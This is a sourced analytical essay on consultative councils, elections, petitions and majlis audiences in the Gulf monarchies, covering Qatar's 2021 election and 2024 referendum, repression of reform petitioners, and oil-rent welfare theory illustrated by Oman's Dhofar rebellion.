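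The electoral law, which the emir approved on 29 July 2021, divided Qataris into two classes. Citizens of "original" nationality, mainly those whose families had settled in Qatar before 1930, could vote from age 18 and could stand for election. Naturalized citizens could not stand, and could vote only if they proved that their grandfather was born in Qatar. People inherit naturalized status from their parents, even if they are born in Qatar, so the law also excluded many who had been Qatari all their lives. The state does not publish the size of either group, and passports do not show who belongs to which. Some Qataris discovered their status only when they tried to register.

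The same classification already determined how much of the country's gas income a citizen could receive. A naturalized Qatari has to wait 15 years before applying for a housing loan, and cannot get the free housing or the money for land that the state offers "native" Qataris. For the first five years after naturalization, new citizens also have a weaker legal claim to public jobs. People had complained about these rules for years before the electoral law added another disadvantage.

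### The Al Murra protests of August 2021

Many of the people who could not register belonged to the Al Murra, a semi-nomadic tribe and one of the largest in Qatar. The tribe has historical ties to Saudi Arabia, and when Saudi Arabia led a blockade of Qatar in 2017, some Qataris questioned the loyalty of such families, according to International IDEA's *Stability or Elections*. The ruling family had been at odds with parts of the tribe for longer. From 1996 the state took citizenship away from families of one Al Murra clan, and officials reclassified some of those who got it back after 2005 as naturalized.

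On 8 August 2021, a few days after registration opened, rejected applicants began to complain online. Hazzaa Abu Shraydeh al-Marri, a prominent lawyer, posted a video addressing the emir directly. The same day, the interior ministry referred seven people to prosecutors for "spreading false news" and "stirring up racial and tribal strife". Members of the Al Murra held their first sit-in the next day. Security forces arrested the lawyer at his home on 10 August, and the protesters then moved their daily gatherings to his neighborhood.

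Al Murra members abroad told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had arrested at least 15 people within two weeks. The government replied that it had summoned only a small number, for hate speech, abuse of voters and incitement to violence, and had resolved most of the cases. The sit-ins ended after four days, when the emir promised to consider the tribe's demands, according to its members.

In May 2022 a criminal court sentenced two of the leaders, the lawyer and his brother Rashid, also a lawyer, to life in prison. The charges included contesting laws ratified by the emir and organizing unauthorized public meetings, according to Amnesty International. Two other men were sentenced in their absence, one to life and the other to 15 years. Rashid al-Marri left prison in December 2024 (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Human rights lawyer released, juveniles detained, and corruption in public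 prosecution*, 2025).

### The election of 2 October 2021

The official turnout was 63.5 percent, according to Qatar News Agency's *Shura Council Elections Supervisory Committee Announces Elections' Results, with 63.5% Participation Rate* (2021). The National (2021) reported that state television gave an average turnout of 44.3 percent across the 29 districts with more than one candidate. Averaging by district could explain the 19-point gap only if turnout was much higher in the largest districts than in the others.

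Many candidates also withdrew before the result. The National counted 183 candidates remaining on election day, out of an original 233. Andreas Krieg of King's College London thought that candidates with no chance had stepped aside and endorsed others. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, in *Show elections and the total absence of women's voices* (2021), counted 101 withdrawals on election day and said that the State Security Bureau and other powerful government bodies had put heavy pressure on many candidates. Both explanations could be true of different candidates, but only official pressure would make the result suspect.

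No woman won a seat. Al-Hajri (2021), in *Qatar's First Ordinary Session of the Elected Shura Council*, traces this to how the government drew the districts. Qataris voted in the area their family or tribe came from, even if they lived elsewhere. This made each contest largely a choice among relatives, and in several districts nearly all the candidates came from a single family or tribe, according to PBS's *In modest step, Qatar holds its 1st legislative council vote*. Men receive visitors and settle tribal affairs in the majlis, a reception room. Women have their own gatherings, but these are domestic and carry less political weight. Al-Hajri argues that both men and women therefore tended to choose a man they expected the authorities to listen to.

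Her explanation suggests that voters saw a council member mainly as the family's representative to the government. That is a reasonable way to vote when the council has little power, because members who cannot compel ministers have to rely on requests, and a well-connected man may get more requests granted than a better legislator would.

### The referendum of November 2024

On 15 October 2024, Qatar's emir proposed returning to an appointed council. "We are all one family in Qatar," he said (ABC News' *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections*), warning that competition within families and tribes could harm their traditions and cohesion. He also argued that nothing important would be lost, since the council was "not a representative parliament in a democratic system" and would keep the same status and powers whether its members were elected or appointed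 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Qatar Considers Shura Council Appointments Instead of Elections*).

The problem in his first argument was real, but the government had helped create it by basing districts on tribal origin, which made relatives compete against each other. The government could have drawn the districts differently. Still, citizens are only about 13 percent of Qatar's population, and family loyalties would probably matter in any election among so few people.

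Equality among citizens was the other official reason. At the first session of the elected council in 2021, the emir told the cabinet to prepare legal changes to promote "equal citizenship", but nothing followed for three years. The 2024 amendments made naturalized citizens eligible to be council members and ministers by dropping the requirement of "original" nationality, but they also ended elections to the council. The emir could instead have let naturalized citizens vote, but this would have given more electoral weight to tribes whose loyalty some Qataris had doubted during the blockade.

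The process took three weeks. A committee of the Shura Council began its review the day after the speech, and on 28 October all 45 members of the council approved the amendments, including the 30 elected members. Two days later the emir called a referendum for 5 November. Turnout was 84 percent. Of the votes cast, 89 percent were in favor, 9.2 percent were against and 1.8 percent were invalid, according to Zawya's *Qatar approves constitutional changes with 89% support* (2024). The more commonly reported figure of 90.6 percent in favor excludes the invalid ballots.

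International IDEA interprets the result as a sign of trust in the leadership at a dangerous time for the region. That may be right, but the conditions make the vote poor evidence of what Qataris wanted. Parties are illegal, voters had six days between the emir's decree and the ballot, and two lawyers had received life sentences partly for contesting laws he had ratified. The question also combined an end to council elections with wider eligibility for seats. The decree invited every adult citizen to take part, including naturalized Qataris who had been unable to vote in 2021. For most of them, the amendments offered eligibility for a seat without taking away anything they had. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, in *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens' right to political participation* (2024), objected that the constitution does not permit amendments that reduce citizens' rights.

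Qatar News Agency's *HH the Amir Issues Amiri Decision Appointing Members of Shura Council* (2025) lists the 49 members the emir appointed in October 2025. Compared with the 2021 election results, the list shows that he kept 26 of the 30 elected members. Three of the four who left share a family name with another man on the list, though large tribes share such names and the men may not be close relatives. When the emir renewed the council in 2017, he kept only 13 members and appointed 28 new ones, but many of the previous members had by then served much longer than four years.

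Women and the Al Murra also did better by appointment than by election. The new council has three women and a member named al-Marri, the surname of the lawyers who led the protests and of many others in the Al Murra. None of the 30 winners in 2021 had that name. It is unclear from his surname whether the state classes him as an original or naturalized citizen. Still, the emir can easily appoint people from groups that would struggle to win a seat, and can just as easily replace them four years later.

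The council's powers over ministers are now uncertain. Gulf House says that members may only ask questions for clarification and can no longer hold ministers politically responsible. *The Shura Council*, a page by Qatar's Government Communications Office, also lists interpellation, if a third of the members agree, but mentions no vote of confidence afterwards. Qataris still elect a 29-member municipal council, whose proposals about local services the government may ignore. Turnout in the June 2023 election was 40.8 percent.

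### The councils of the UAE, Oman and Saudi Arabia

The councils in the other three states range from an elected chamber in Oman to a fully appointed one in Saudi Arabia. The table compares all four national councils. Most entries come from Gulf House, and some of the Qatari ones come from the official page.

| Council | How members get their seats | Who votes | Power over bills and the budget | Power over ministers |
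|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar: Shura Council | The emir appoints all of them | Nobody since 2024 | Proposes and approves laws; approves the budget | Questions; interpellation, according to the government |
| UAE: Federal National Council | Half by election, half by appointment | Citizens whom the authorities select | Debates and votes on both, but its opinion does not bind the government | Questions only |
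| Oman: Shura Council | All by election | Registered citizens over 21, except security personnel | Set by a law of 2021 | Limited oversight |
| Saudi Arabia: Consultative Council | The king appoints all of them | Nobody | Non-binding advice | None |

The UAE's Federal National Council has 40 members. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have eight each, Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah six each, and the three smallest emirates four each. The constitution lets each emirate decide how to choose its members. The rulers appointed all of them until late 2006, when the UAE held its first election, for half of the seats. The ruler of each emirate picked a limited number of citizens for an electoral college, and citizens could not register themselves. The authorities still choose the voters, and a guide from the National Elections Committee, not a law, regulates the process. In the fifth election, in October 2023, only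 44 percent of the voters the authorities had selected took part.

The council may approve, amend or reject bills, the federal budget and treaties, but the president can issue laws without its agreement. Members cannot propose bills, set up inquiries or withdraw confidence from a minister. Under Article 92 of the constitution, the cabinet can prohibit debate on any subject in the "supreme interests of the Union". The council also has no say over the governments of the seven emirates, each of which has its own ruler. Sharjah is the only emirate with its own elected advisory council.

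Oman has the widest franchise of the four. Voters elect the Shura Council, one of the two chambers of parliament (the Council of Oman), and the sultan appoints the other, the State Council. Soldiers, police and other security personnel cannot vote or stand until two years after they leave the service. For the most recent election, in October 2023, 49.67 percent of Omanis over 21 registered, and 65.88 percent of those registered voted, so about a third of adult Omanis took part. The official turnout of almost 66 percent makes the election look more popular than it was, but a third of all adults is still a far broader electorate than a list of voters chosen by the government.

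In January 2021, Sultan Haitham bin Tariq issued a new Basic Law, Oman's equivalent of a constitution. The previous one contained detailed articles on the Council of Oman, but the new one left the council's powers to a separate law. That law ended the council's financial and administrative independence but allowed each chamber to write its own internal rules. Moving the council's powers out of the Basic Law weakened their protection less than it would in many countries, because the sultan also issues the Basic Law without a referendum, and no court can rule on whether a decree violates it.

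In Saudi Arabia, the king appoints a chairman and 150 members to the Consultative Council. Only the king can enact laws, and the government can disregard the council's advice. Gulf House finds that the council took little part in public debates during its eight terms between 1993 and 2022.

Saudis have voted only for municipal councils, in 2005, 2011 and 2015. Voters chose two thirds of the members and the minister for municipal affairs appointed the rest. In 2019 the country had 285 councils, with 2,106 elected members out of 3,159. The government extended the last councils' term by two years, then announced in December 2021 that the term had ended. The municipal law requires the government to set a date for new elections, but by 2025 the government had neither done so nor explained the delay. No ruler's speech or referendum declared an end to voting, and officially it may not have ended.

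Some Kuwaiti ministers resigned before deputies could hold a binding vote to remove them, but officials in these four countries have no comparable reason to give way to their councils. The councils may still have more influence than their formal powers give them, since a Saudi or Emirati official may drop a proposal after hearing from members in private. Qatar's elected council unanimously approved the amendments that ended elections to it, which is its best-documented decision.

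### Why rulers keep councils they can overrule

The common view that the councils exist to impress foreigners fits the timing of Qatar's 2021 election, but it does not explain Oman's ten Shura Council terms or Qatar's municipal elections, which have received little foreign attention. Daraj's *Qatar New Election Law Leads to Anger and Arrests* treats the 2021 election as part of an effort to improve the country's image before it hosted the 2022 football World Cup, and the emir abolished elections two years after the tournament. But Qatar could have impressed foreigners more by voting earlier, for example after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when hopes for democracy in the region were high, and it let that year's promise of an election lapse. The 2021 election also brought bad publicity by drawing attention to a citizenship law that few people outside Qatar had heard of.

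Qatar's membership lists fit better with co-optation, in which a ruler gives influential people status and access so that they have something to lose by opposing him. Al-Hajri similarly argues that the election reproduced the existing order and gave it legitimacy. If a seat mainly honors a family, it should make little difference whether voters or the emir fill it, and the emir did keep nearly all of the elected members. Co-optation also explains why he might see elections as harmful. A contested vote in a tribal district publicly humiliates the losers within a family whose support he wants, whereas he can appoint one man without humiliating that man's cousins. The emir gave a similar reason for ending elections.

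The same facts partly support another theory, that councils give rulers information. Where newspapers and parties cannot criticize the government freely, a ruler has trouble finding out what people are angry about until they protest. The Government Communications Office describes the Shura Council as a bridge between the leadership and the people. Perhaps the emir kept 26 elected members because the vote had shown him whom their communities respected. But he learned of the anger over citizenship before the council had met, from rejected applicants, a YouTube video and the sit-ins, and the state then imprisoned the people who had expressed it most clearly. A government that wanted honest reports would have reason to protect such people. The UAE's method is even less suited to gathering opinions, because the rulers ask only citizens they have selected.

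Some supporters of the councils see them as a slow start on real representation. Al-Hajri, despite her criticism, called the elected council a crucial step toward a constitutional emirate. If this view were right, the electorate, the share of elected seats or the councils' powers should grow and not shrink again. Most of the evidence since 2021 contradicts this view. Qatar has returned to appointment, Saudi Arabia has let its municipal elections lapse, and Oman's council has lost its financial independence. After five elections, the UAE still elects only half of its council's members. A reversal need not be permanent, since Kuwait's Assembly came back twice, but its return in 1992 followed an invasion and was not a case of rulers gradually extending rights by choice.

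A ruler may want a council for several reasons at once, but the theories make different predictions that researchers could check. If councils mainly supply information, governments should revise bills more often when members report discontent about, say, housing or prices, and comparing drafts from before and after debate would show the changes. If councils serve co-optation, members' families should receive land, contracts and jobs, whether or not any bill changes. If a council is meant for display, it should become more active before foreign events and less active afterwards. Real representation would require a rarer event, in which the council refused a bill the ruler wanted and he did not then issue it by decree.

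Kuwait's deputies passed this last test when they refused to renew the debt law. Qatar's elected council had only three years to do the same. An appointed council is less likely to do so, because the emir can replace its members at the end of their term. When he proposed replacing elections with appointments, he said that there were "many ways to consult with the Qatari people". Without elections to the national council, citizens depend on those other ways to be heard.

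## Audiences, diwaniyas and petitions

The best known of these other ways is the majlis, an audience at which a ruler, prince or governor receives visitors and hears their requests. According to Time, a 1952 decree by King Abdulaziz of Saudi Arabia confirmed every subject's right to approach his ruler, whether a tribal sheikh, a governor or the king. Kuwaitis also have the diwaniya, a gathering hosted by a citizen that politicians attend as guests. People in several Gulf states have also sent their rulers written petitions. Rulers have treated requests for jobs very differently from requests for an elected parliament.

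### A father's request to Prince Sultan

*Majlis*, a 1985 NZPA-AP news report, describes an audience that Prince Sultan, the Saudi defense minister, held in Riyadh. About 400 people came, some in gilt-bordered cloaks and others in torn sandals. Nobody searched them, although a gunman had killed King Faisal in his palace ten years earlier. Visitors handed the prince written petitions and explained their grievances aloud.

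One Bedouin man complained that the army was transferring his only son from Riyadh to Tabuk, in the northern desert. Prince Sultan replied that the son was a soldier and his country had a right to him. The man answered that a father's rights came before the country's. Sultan smiled and signed a slip of paper granting the request.

Sultan could decide on the spot because he ran the ministry that had ordered the transfer. He did not change any rule about only sons, and the army presumably had to send someone else to Tabuk. A disabled man in his early eighties then asked for a specially equipped car like those Sultan had given others, and Sultan promised him one. Other visitors wanted apartments, jobs or money to marry additional wives.

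The king's own majlis worked more slowly. According to the Library of Congress' *The Royal Diwan*, each visitor to Kings Khalid and Fahd explained his complaint and handed over a written version, which the king studied and answered at a later session. Petitioners typically wanted the king to intervene with the bureaucracy. Neither account mentions a record of refusals or anyone a disappointed petitioner could appeal to. Sultan may have been more generous because he knew a reporter was watching, and a single visit cannot show how often princes refused.

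Defenders of the tradition see it as a substitute for elections. "We do not vote or have political parties," a Jidda merchant, Kamel Musaihel, told the agency, but he said Saudis could go to the king or any prince at any time and speak freely. The scholar Joseph Kéchichian writes that because God commands Muslim rulers to seek advice, the Saudi right to petition "remained absolute" even though press freedom was haphazard.

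### Complaint portals

In 2014 the Saudi royal court opened Tawasul (Arabic for "communication"), a website where citizens could complain about government services. *Saudis get Internet hotline to the king* (The Express Tribune, 2014) reported that the site would forward every message to King Abdullah. He was 90, so officials presumably had to choose what he read. Riyadh's city government has a similar service for individuals and businesses to send requests to the mayor, and promises to review each one carefully (Riyadh Municipality, *Electronic Petition Service*).

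A website may suit people who would feel unwelcome in a hall full of men. It also stores each request, so governments could easily publish how many they receive, how many they grant and how long they take to answer. Such figures are hard to find. There is an official count for the Board of Grievances, which runs Saudi Arabia's administrative courts. The board handled 1,146,846 judicial requests from January to July 2026, according to Ajel News' *Board of Grievances processes over 1.1 million judicial requests in 2026* (2026). That total includes registrations, appeals and objections, so one dispute can produce several requests. It measures the use of courts, where a person who loses can appeal, and doesn't measure how the king or the mayor answers complaints.

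### The diwaniya in Kuwaiti law and elections

At a majlis the citizen has to visit the powerful man, but a Kuwaiti politician who wants support has to visit citizens at their diwaniyas. This was practical because electorates were small for most of Kuwait's history. In the June 1990 election, when only some men could vote, some candidates won with as few as 150 votes (Human Rights Watch), and a candidate could meet that many people in a few living rooms. The National's *Kuwait makes stuttering political progress* calls diwaniyas "the bedrock of Kuwaiti democracy".

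Article 44 of the constitution lets people meet without permission or notice and forbids security forces to attend private meetings. But under a 1979 law, any gathering of more than 20 people could count as a public meeting (Right of Assembly's *The International Human Rights Framework on the Right of Peaceful Assembly*). The government could therefore require a permit for a crowded political diwaniya.

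The Constitutional Court ruled on this law in May 2006, in the case of two lawyers who faced up to two years in prison for holding a meeting without a permit. The judges struck down only the part on public meetings, as Humoud Alfadhli, a law professor at Kuwait University, explains. A cable from the US Embassy in Kuwait, *Freedom Agenda* (2006), wrongly reported that the court had revoked the whole law. In 2015 the court upheld the part on marches and demonstrations, which left Kuwaitis with more freedom to talk politics indoors than to protest in the street.

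### The Monday diwaniyas of 1989 and 1990

Kuwaitis had tested the constitution's protection of diwaniyas long before the ruling. After the emir closed the National Assembly in 1986, the government put censors in newspaper offices and banned public assemblies. In October 1989, former deputies began a campaign to bring the Assembly back and held meetings that became known as the Monday diwaniyas. By that winter the meetings drew up to 8,000 people, according to organizers cited by the Los Angeles Times (1991), and police broke up many of them.

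On 8 January 1990, two thousand people gathered in the town of al-Jahra to hear former deputies. Security forces beat some of them, including a 70-year-old former deputy. The next day the government banned all meetings about "concrete national issues", even in diwaniyas. Police dispersed another gathering two weeks later and held ten people for a fortnight without charge.

In April the government announced the National Council, with 50 elected and 25 appointed members. In *A Military Solution Will Destroy Kuwait* (Halliday 1991), the opposition leader Ahmad al-Khatib said that the rulers "did not respond" to the movement's demands and had offered a body with no power at all. Twenty-six former deputies called for a boycott. On 8 May, despite Article 44's protection of private meetings, police raided a diwaniya at the home of Abdel Mohsen Farhan al-Farhan and arrested al-Khatib and others.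 Middle East Watch's *Widespread Arrests in Kuwait* (1990) reports that the interior ministry said it was holding al-Khatib for addressing an illegal meeting. The government later released all the detained politicians on bail, and the emir pardoned them before any trial.

The election went ahead in June despite the boycott, and 62 percent of the eligible men voted. The Assembly had still not reopened when Iraq invaded in August. But the campaign had kept the former deputies organized, and 32 of them belonged to the Constitutional Movement, which pressed the exiled government for reform that autumn. At the Jeddah conference in October, the crown prince pledged to restore the 1962 constitution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Prince Bows to Moves for Reforms* (1990). Human Rights Watch found his wording weaker than the opposition wanted, because he promised only steps "guided by"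 the constitution after liberation.

Herb's theory explains why the ruling family needed its citizens' support that autumn, and the diwaniyas help explain why an organized opposition was ready to ask for something in return.

### Saudi petitions and the duty to advise

The diwaniya movement wanted to restore a parliament, while Saudis and Emiratis petitioned for elected parliaments that their countries had never had. The table lists their main petitions. Its sources are MERIP's *Seeking a Social Contract for Saudi Arabia* (2003) and Dawn for 2003, Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2011) for the later Saudi petitions, and Capital FM's *UAE activists demand direct elections* for the UAE.

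| Petition | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, January 2003: "Vision" | 104 men | Directly elected national and regional councils, independent courts, free expression |
| Saudi Arabia, April 2003: "Partners in One Nation" | 450 Shia men and women | An end to discrimination, and Shia representation in senior posts |
| Saudi Arabia, December 2003: appeal for constitutional reform | 116 people | Rapid steps toward a constitutional system |
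| Saudi Arabia, February 2011: youth petition | More than 40 people | An elected parliament and a separation of powers |
| Saudi Arabia, February 2011: "Toward a State of Rights and Institutions" | More than 1,550 people | An elected parliament with full legislative powers, and a prime minister other than the king |
| Saudi Arabia, February 2011: "National Declaration for Reform" | More than 330 people | Elections at every level and protection of rights |
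| UAE, March 2011 | 133 people | Direct election of the whole Federal National Council, with legislative powers |

The January 2003 signatories addressed Crown Prince Abdullah, who was governing for the ailing King Fahd. They praised his open meetings with citizens, then asked for limits on public spending, savings for future generations and an elected council to monitor the government. They tried to give him the document in person but failed, so they mailed it (Al-Bab's *Saudi National Reform Document*). Abdullah then met 34 of them for three hours.

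He also met the Shia petitioners. His rival Prince Nayif, the interior minister, dismissed the January petition, saying "no to change, yes to development". Hajib al-Khunayzi, who had signed it, thought change would come anyway and told an interviewer, "It's better that it happen from above." In September, 306 men and women, both Sunni and Shia, signed another petition (Carnegie Endowment (2008)).

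In March 2004 Saudi authorities arrested 12 petitioners. They released nine who signed a pledge to stop petitioning and prosecuted the three who refused, according to Human Rights Watch (2005). In May 2005 a court sentenced Ali al-Dumaini to nine years in prison, Abdullah al-Hamid to seven and Matruk al-Falih to six. Their lawyer was already in jail for discussing the case on television. King Abdullah pardoned all four when he took the throne that August. Other activists from the group still could not travel abroad three years later, according to Common Dreams (2008).

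Sources disagree about which petition led to the arrests. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2005) cites the January 2003 petition, but AsiaNews (2004) cites the December one. The December petition seems more likely, since the arrests came three months after it and Abdullah had received the January signatories politely.

The judges named no law that the three men had broken. They objected that the men had addressed the public about the system of rule in a manner "contrary to the principle of mutual advice with the ruler". The ruling shows a limit to Kéchichian's "absolute" right, because the court accepted the religious tradition of advice but used it to punish people for seeking other citizens' support. A ruler can easily ignore private advice, since nobody else needs to know that he received it.

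The revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt encouraged Saudi petitioners to go public in 2011. Nearly 2,000 people signed, including Islamist clerics who had opposed the king's promotion of women in public life. Signatories of the largest petition wanted the council to be able to question the prime minister (Global Voices' *Saudi Arabia* (2011)). The king held that office, so they also asked him to give it up. The "National Declaration" complained that the government had welcomed the petition of January 2003 but then carried out very little of what it promised (emtiazdiab, *A Call From Saudi Intellectuals to the Political Leadership* (2011)).

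By the end of February the government had reportedly blocked a website carrying one of the petitions but had not arrested anyone for signing. It was harsher toward attempts to organize. Intelligence officers arrested five men a week after they asked the Royal Court to recognize what would have been the country's first political party (Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2011)). The World (2016) found no evidence of wide national support for the petitions, though signing could lead to detention, so the number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many Saudis agreed.

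### The Emirati petition and two mass trials

In February 2011 the president of the UAE enlarged the list of citizens allowed to vote for half of the Federal National Council. On 9 March, 133 Emiratis published a petition asking him to let every citizen vote for every member. They justified this by calling participation in decisions part of the "traditions and culture of this nation" (Shaheen, *Activists seek direct and universal FNC elections*). The government let 135,308 people vote that September (UAE Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs, *Federal National Council Elections 2011*), but the council remained advisory.

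The authorities arrested five activists who had signed the petition. Prosecutors accused them of inciting others to break the law, endangering state security and insulting the country's leaders (MEED's *Cautious political reform in the UAE*). In April the national associations of jurists and teachers joined another public appeal for democracy. The social affairs minister replaced their elected boards with appointed ones, according to Human Rights Watch.

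In January 2013, prosecutors charged 94 people with running an organization that aimed to overthrow the government. The court convicted 69 of them, eight in their absence, and sentenced them to between seven and 15 years in prison. MENA Rights Group's *The “UAE84” case* (2026) treats the trial as a response to the petition. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025) connects the prosecutions to the Justice and Dignity Committee, an independent advocacy group formed in 2010. The charges concerned an organization rather than the signing of a petition, but the petition and the group belonged to the same small reform movement, and the authorities suppressed both.

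Some prisoners remained in detention after finishing their terms. In December 2023 the UAE put 78 people and six organizations on trial, and at least 60 of the defendants already had convictions from 2013. Prosecutors now described the Justice and Dignity Committee as a secret terrorist organization, but according to MENA Rights Group they did not accuse anyone of a new offense. In July 2024 the court imposed 43 life sentences and ten shorter terms, and dismissed the cases against 24 people. The Federal Supreme Court rejected the convicts' appeals in March 2025 after a single hearing. In June it convicted the other 24, which raised the number of life sentences to 67 and left one of the 78 people acquitted.

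The lawyer Hadef al-Aowis was a defendant in both trials. Police arrested him in September 2012, and he completed a ten-year sentence in September 2022. The authorities kept him in prison after that, and the new court then sentenced him to life (MENA Rights Group's *Human rights lawyer Hadef al-Aowis sentenced to life imprisonment*).

### Whether an audience makes a ruler accountable

The majlis can make civil servants accountable. Many Saudis who petitioned the king wanted him to overrule a government office, and an official who knows that an angry citizen may soon reach the king has a reason to behave better. The majlis can also be quicker than a court. But it makes officials accountable to the king, who is accountable to nobody. A petitioner who objects to the king's own decision can only ask him to reconsider.

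Defenders could reply that a ruler has a reputation to protect. A prince known for generosity would lose face if he turned away a disabled old man in front of hundreds of guests, and a ruler who snubs a large tribe or the leading merchants may need them later. Kuwait's pardons of 1990 and the Qatari emir's promise in 2021 to consider the Al Murra's demands are consistent with this. Yet the Kuwaiti emir went ahead with his weaker council, and a Qatari court later sentenced two Al Murra protest leaders to life in prison. Reputation may influence how gently a ruler treats well-connected people, but in these cases it did not make him share power.

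Personal favors can co-opt ordinary families, just as council seats can co-opt prominent ones. The men at Prince Sultan's majlis praised his generosity, and some recited poems. A family that owes its apartment to a prince may hesitate to sign a petition against his government. Such favors are also unfair to people who do not attend the majlis. If the law had entitled disabled people to a car, a man in a distant village could have claimed one without meeting a prince.

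Many residents cannot use these channels on equal terms. The 1985 report describes only male petitioners. No woman signed the Saudi petition of January 2003, though women signed two others that year. Most foreigners have even less access. The king's majlis was for Saudi citizens, and Kuwait's 1979 law barred non-Kuwaitis from public gatherings, a rule that a United Nations committee criticized in 2016.

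Gulf House's *Results of the Fifth Edition* (2024), an assessment with funding from the US National Endowment for Democracy, found that people in all six monarchies still had only a limited role in independent oversight of government performance and spending. The majlis does not fill this gap, because a visitor can ask for money without learning how the government spends the rest of its money. The Saudi petitioners of 2003 praised Abdullah for his open meetings but also asked for an elected council that could check the accounts.

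## Oman and the question of why rulers with oil money fund welfare

All six Gulf monarchies had built generous welfare systems by the 1970s, even though a ruler who lives on oil has no obvious financial reason to build public schools. He does not need the extra tax that educated people would pay. When he grants favors at a majlis, he can choose whom he helps and expect gratitude in return, but a public school helps thousands of families he will never meet.

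Rentier state theory predicts that rulers with oil money will buy off the whole population. Formal models of dictatorship, which work out mathematically what a self-interested ruler would do, predict that these rulers will neglect the population instead. In these models, the ruler gains little from a productive population and fears that educated people will organize against him.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, the political scientists Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue that rulers with oil money keep it within a small circle unless an organized movement with popular support threatens to overthrow them. Rulers then spend widely to draw people away from the movement. If this is right, citizens of a rentier state still have leverage because they might stop obeying, even though the state doesn't depend on their taxes or labor.

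### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog introduce the puzzle by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in natural resource rent between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos bin Said began his long reign in Oman and Teodoro Obiang began his in Equatorial Guinea. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children born in 1971 died young. By 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109 over the same period and remained above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Obiang's small entourage monopolized the oil money, and the country had hardly any public administration outside the security services.

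The comparison shows that oil rent alone does not lead rulers to fund clinics, but it exaggerates the difference between the two rulers. The incomes match only from 1995, while the mortality figures start in 1971. Oman was already exporting oil then, and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the 1990s. Part of the gap therefore reflects how long each government had the money. Still, after some fifteen years of comparable income, about one child in nine was dying in Equatorial Guinea.

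Eibl and Hertog do not trace what threats Obiang faced, so comparing his country with Oman cannot show that a threat made the difference. Oman's own history is better evidence, because the country had oil for several years before its government began spending the money on its people.

### The Dhofar rebellion

Sultan Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father, ruled Oman when companies found oil there in the mid-1960s. He was determined to stay out of debt, and he stalled the few health and education projects he had started. He also thought that schools produced rebels. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. In 1968 he budgeted 75 percent of spending for defense, 1.3 percent for health and 0.8 percent for education.

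A rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, Oman's southern region. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and took the name Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arabian Gulf. They now wanted to overthrow the sultan and the other monarchs of the Arabian coast. Their main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbors became richer. Hunger and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary fighters than Marxist doctrine did.

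By 1969 a second movement was organizing discontented young Omanis outside Dhofar, and British officials doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. This group's attack on the armed forces in the country's heartland prompted Qaboos and his British backers to depose Said in July 1970.

Qaboos announced schools, health facilities and water distribution within days. Government spending more than doubled, from 20.6 million rials to 46 million in 1971, and rose by another 70 percent in 1972. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics grew from 13 to 29. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. By that reasoning, Qaboos was wise to spend heavily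 and quickly.

He also spent heavily on the army. In 1975, 45 percent of a budget of more than 500 million rials went to defense and security. Iran had been providing military help since late 1972, and by 1976 the government had defeated the rebels. British diplomats reported as early as 1970 that civilian government was winning Dhofaris back, but because the government was also fighting a war, it is impossible to say how much of the victory was due to schools and clinics.

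The timing supports Eibl and Hertog's argument, since oil income did not lead to mass welfare until the rebellion threatened the capital. Yet Said faced that rebellion for five years and hardly changed his policy. The threat led to welfare spending because other people in the regime were frightened enough to remove him. A ruler with no ambitious son, or no impatient foreign patron, might have held out longer.

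Britain's role is the hardest part of the case to interpret. Oman was under British protection until 1971, and its British advisers had long wanted hospitals and schools, so the push for welfare may have come from them rather than from Qaboos. Eibl and Hertog respond by citing confidential British reports that describe Qaboos repeatedly asking for development projects. They point out that diplomats had no reason to flatter him in private and had freely criticized his father. This is a reasonable response, although officials who had just helped install him may also have wanted to believe they had chosen well.

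Archives on the other Gulf monarchies contain similar stories. In Abu Dhabi, tribal leaders threatened to mobilize against a ruler who would not spend his oil money. In 1966 his brother Zayed replaced him, with British support, and began a rapid development program. Qatar expanded public services after protests in 1963. Dubai's ruler approvingly quoted King Faisal of Saudi Arabia's saying that "revolution comes from poverty". But all the Gulf monarchies faced nationalist or leftist opposition in these decades, so nobody can tell from the region alone whether rulers with oil money would have funded welfare without such threats.

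### A test across countries

Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide, using data from 1950 onward. They took their measure of threats from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate countries' politics. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts score "anti-system movements", which have a mass base and want to change the political system fundamentally. Eibl and Hertog counted a threat from the first year with a score of at least 3, which means the movement posed a substantial threat to the regime.

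They then separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted a region to break away. They expected only the first kind to lead to broad welfare spending, because better national services do not satisfy people who want self-rule. They put leftist, rightist and religious movements in the first group. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per person.

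The main method, called generalized synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat. It does so from countries that never had one, adjusted to follow the threatened country's earlier path. For each country and year the model is

Y = δT + xβ + λf + ε

Here Y is the welfare outcome, and T changes from 0 to 1 when the threat begins, so δ is the effect of the threat. Measured characteristics such as urbanization and civil war are in x, and β is their influence. Unmeasured trends that many countries share are in f, λ is how strongly a particular country follows them, and ε is random error. The model estimates f from the unthreatened countries and λ from each threatened country's years before the threat. It then predicts what each threatened country's welfare outcome would have been in later years without the threat. The estimated effect is the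 actual outcome minus the predicted one.

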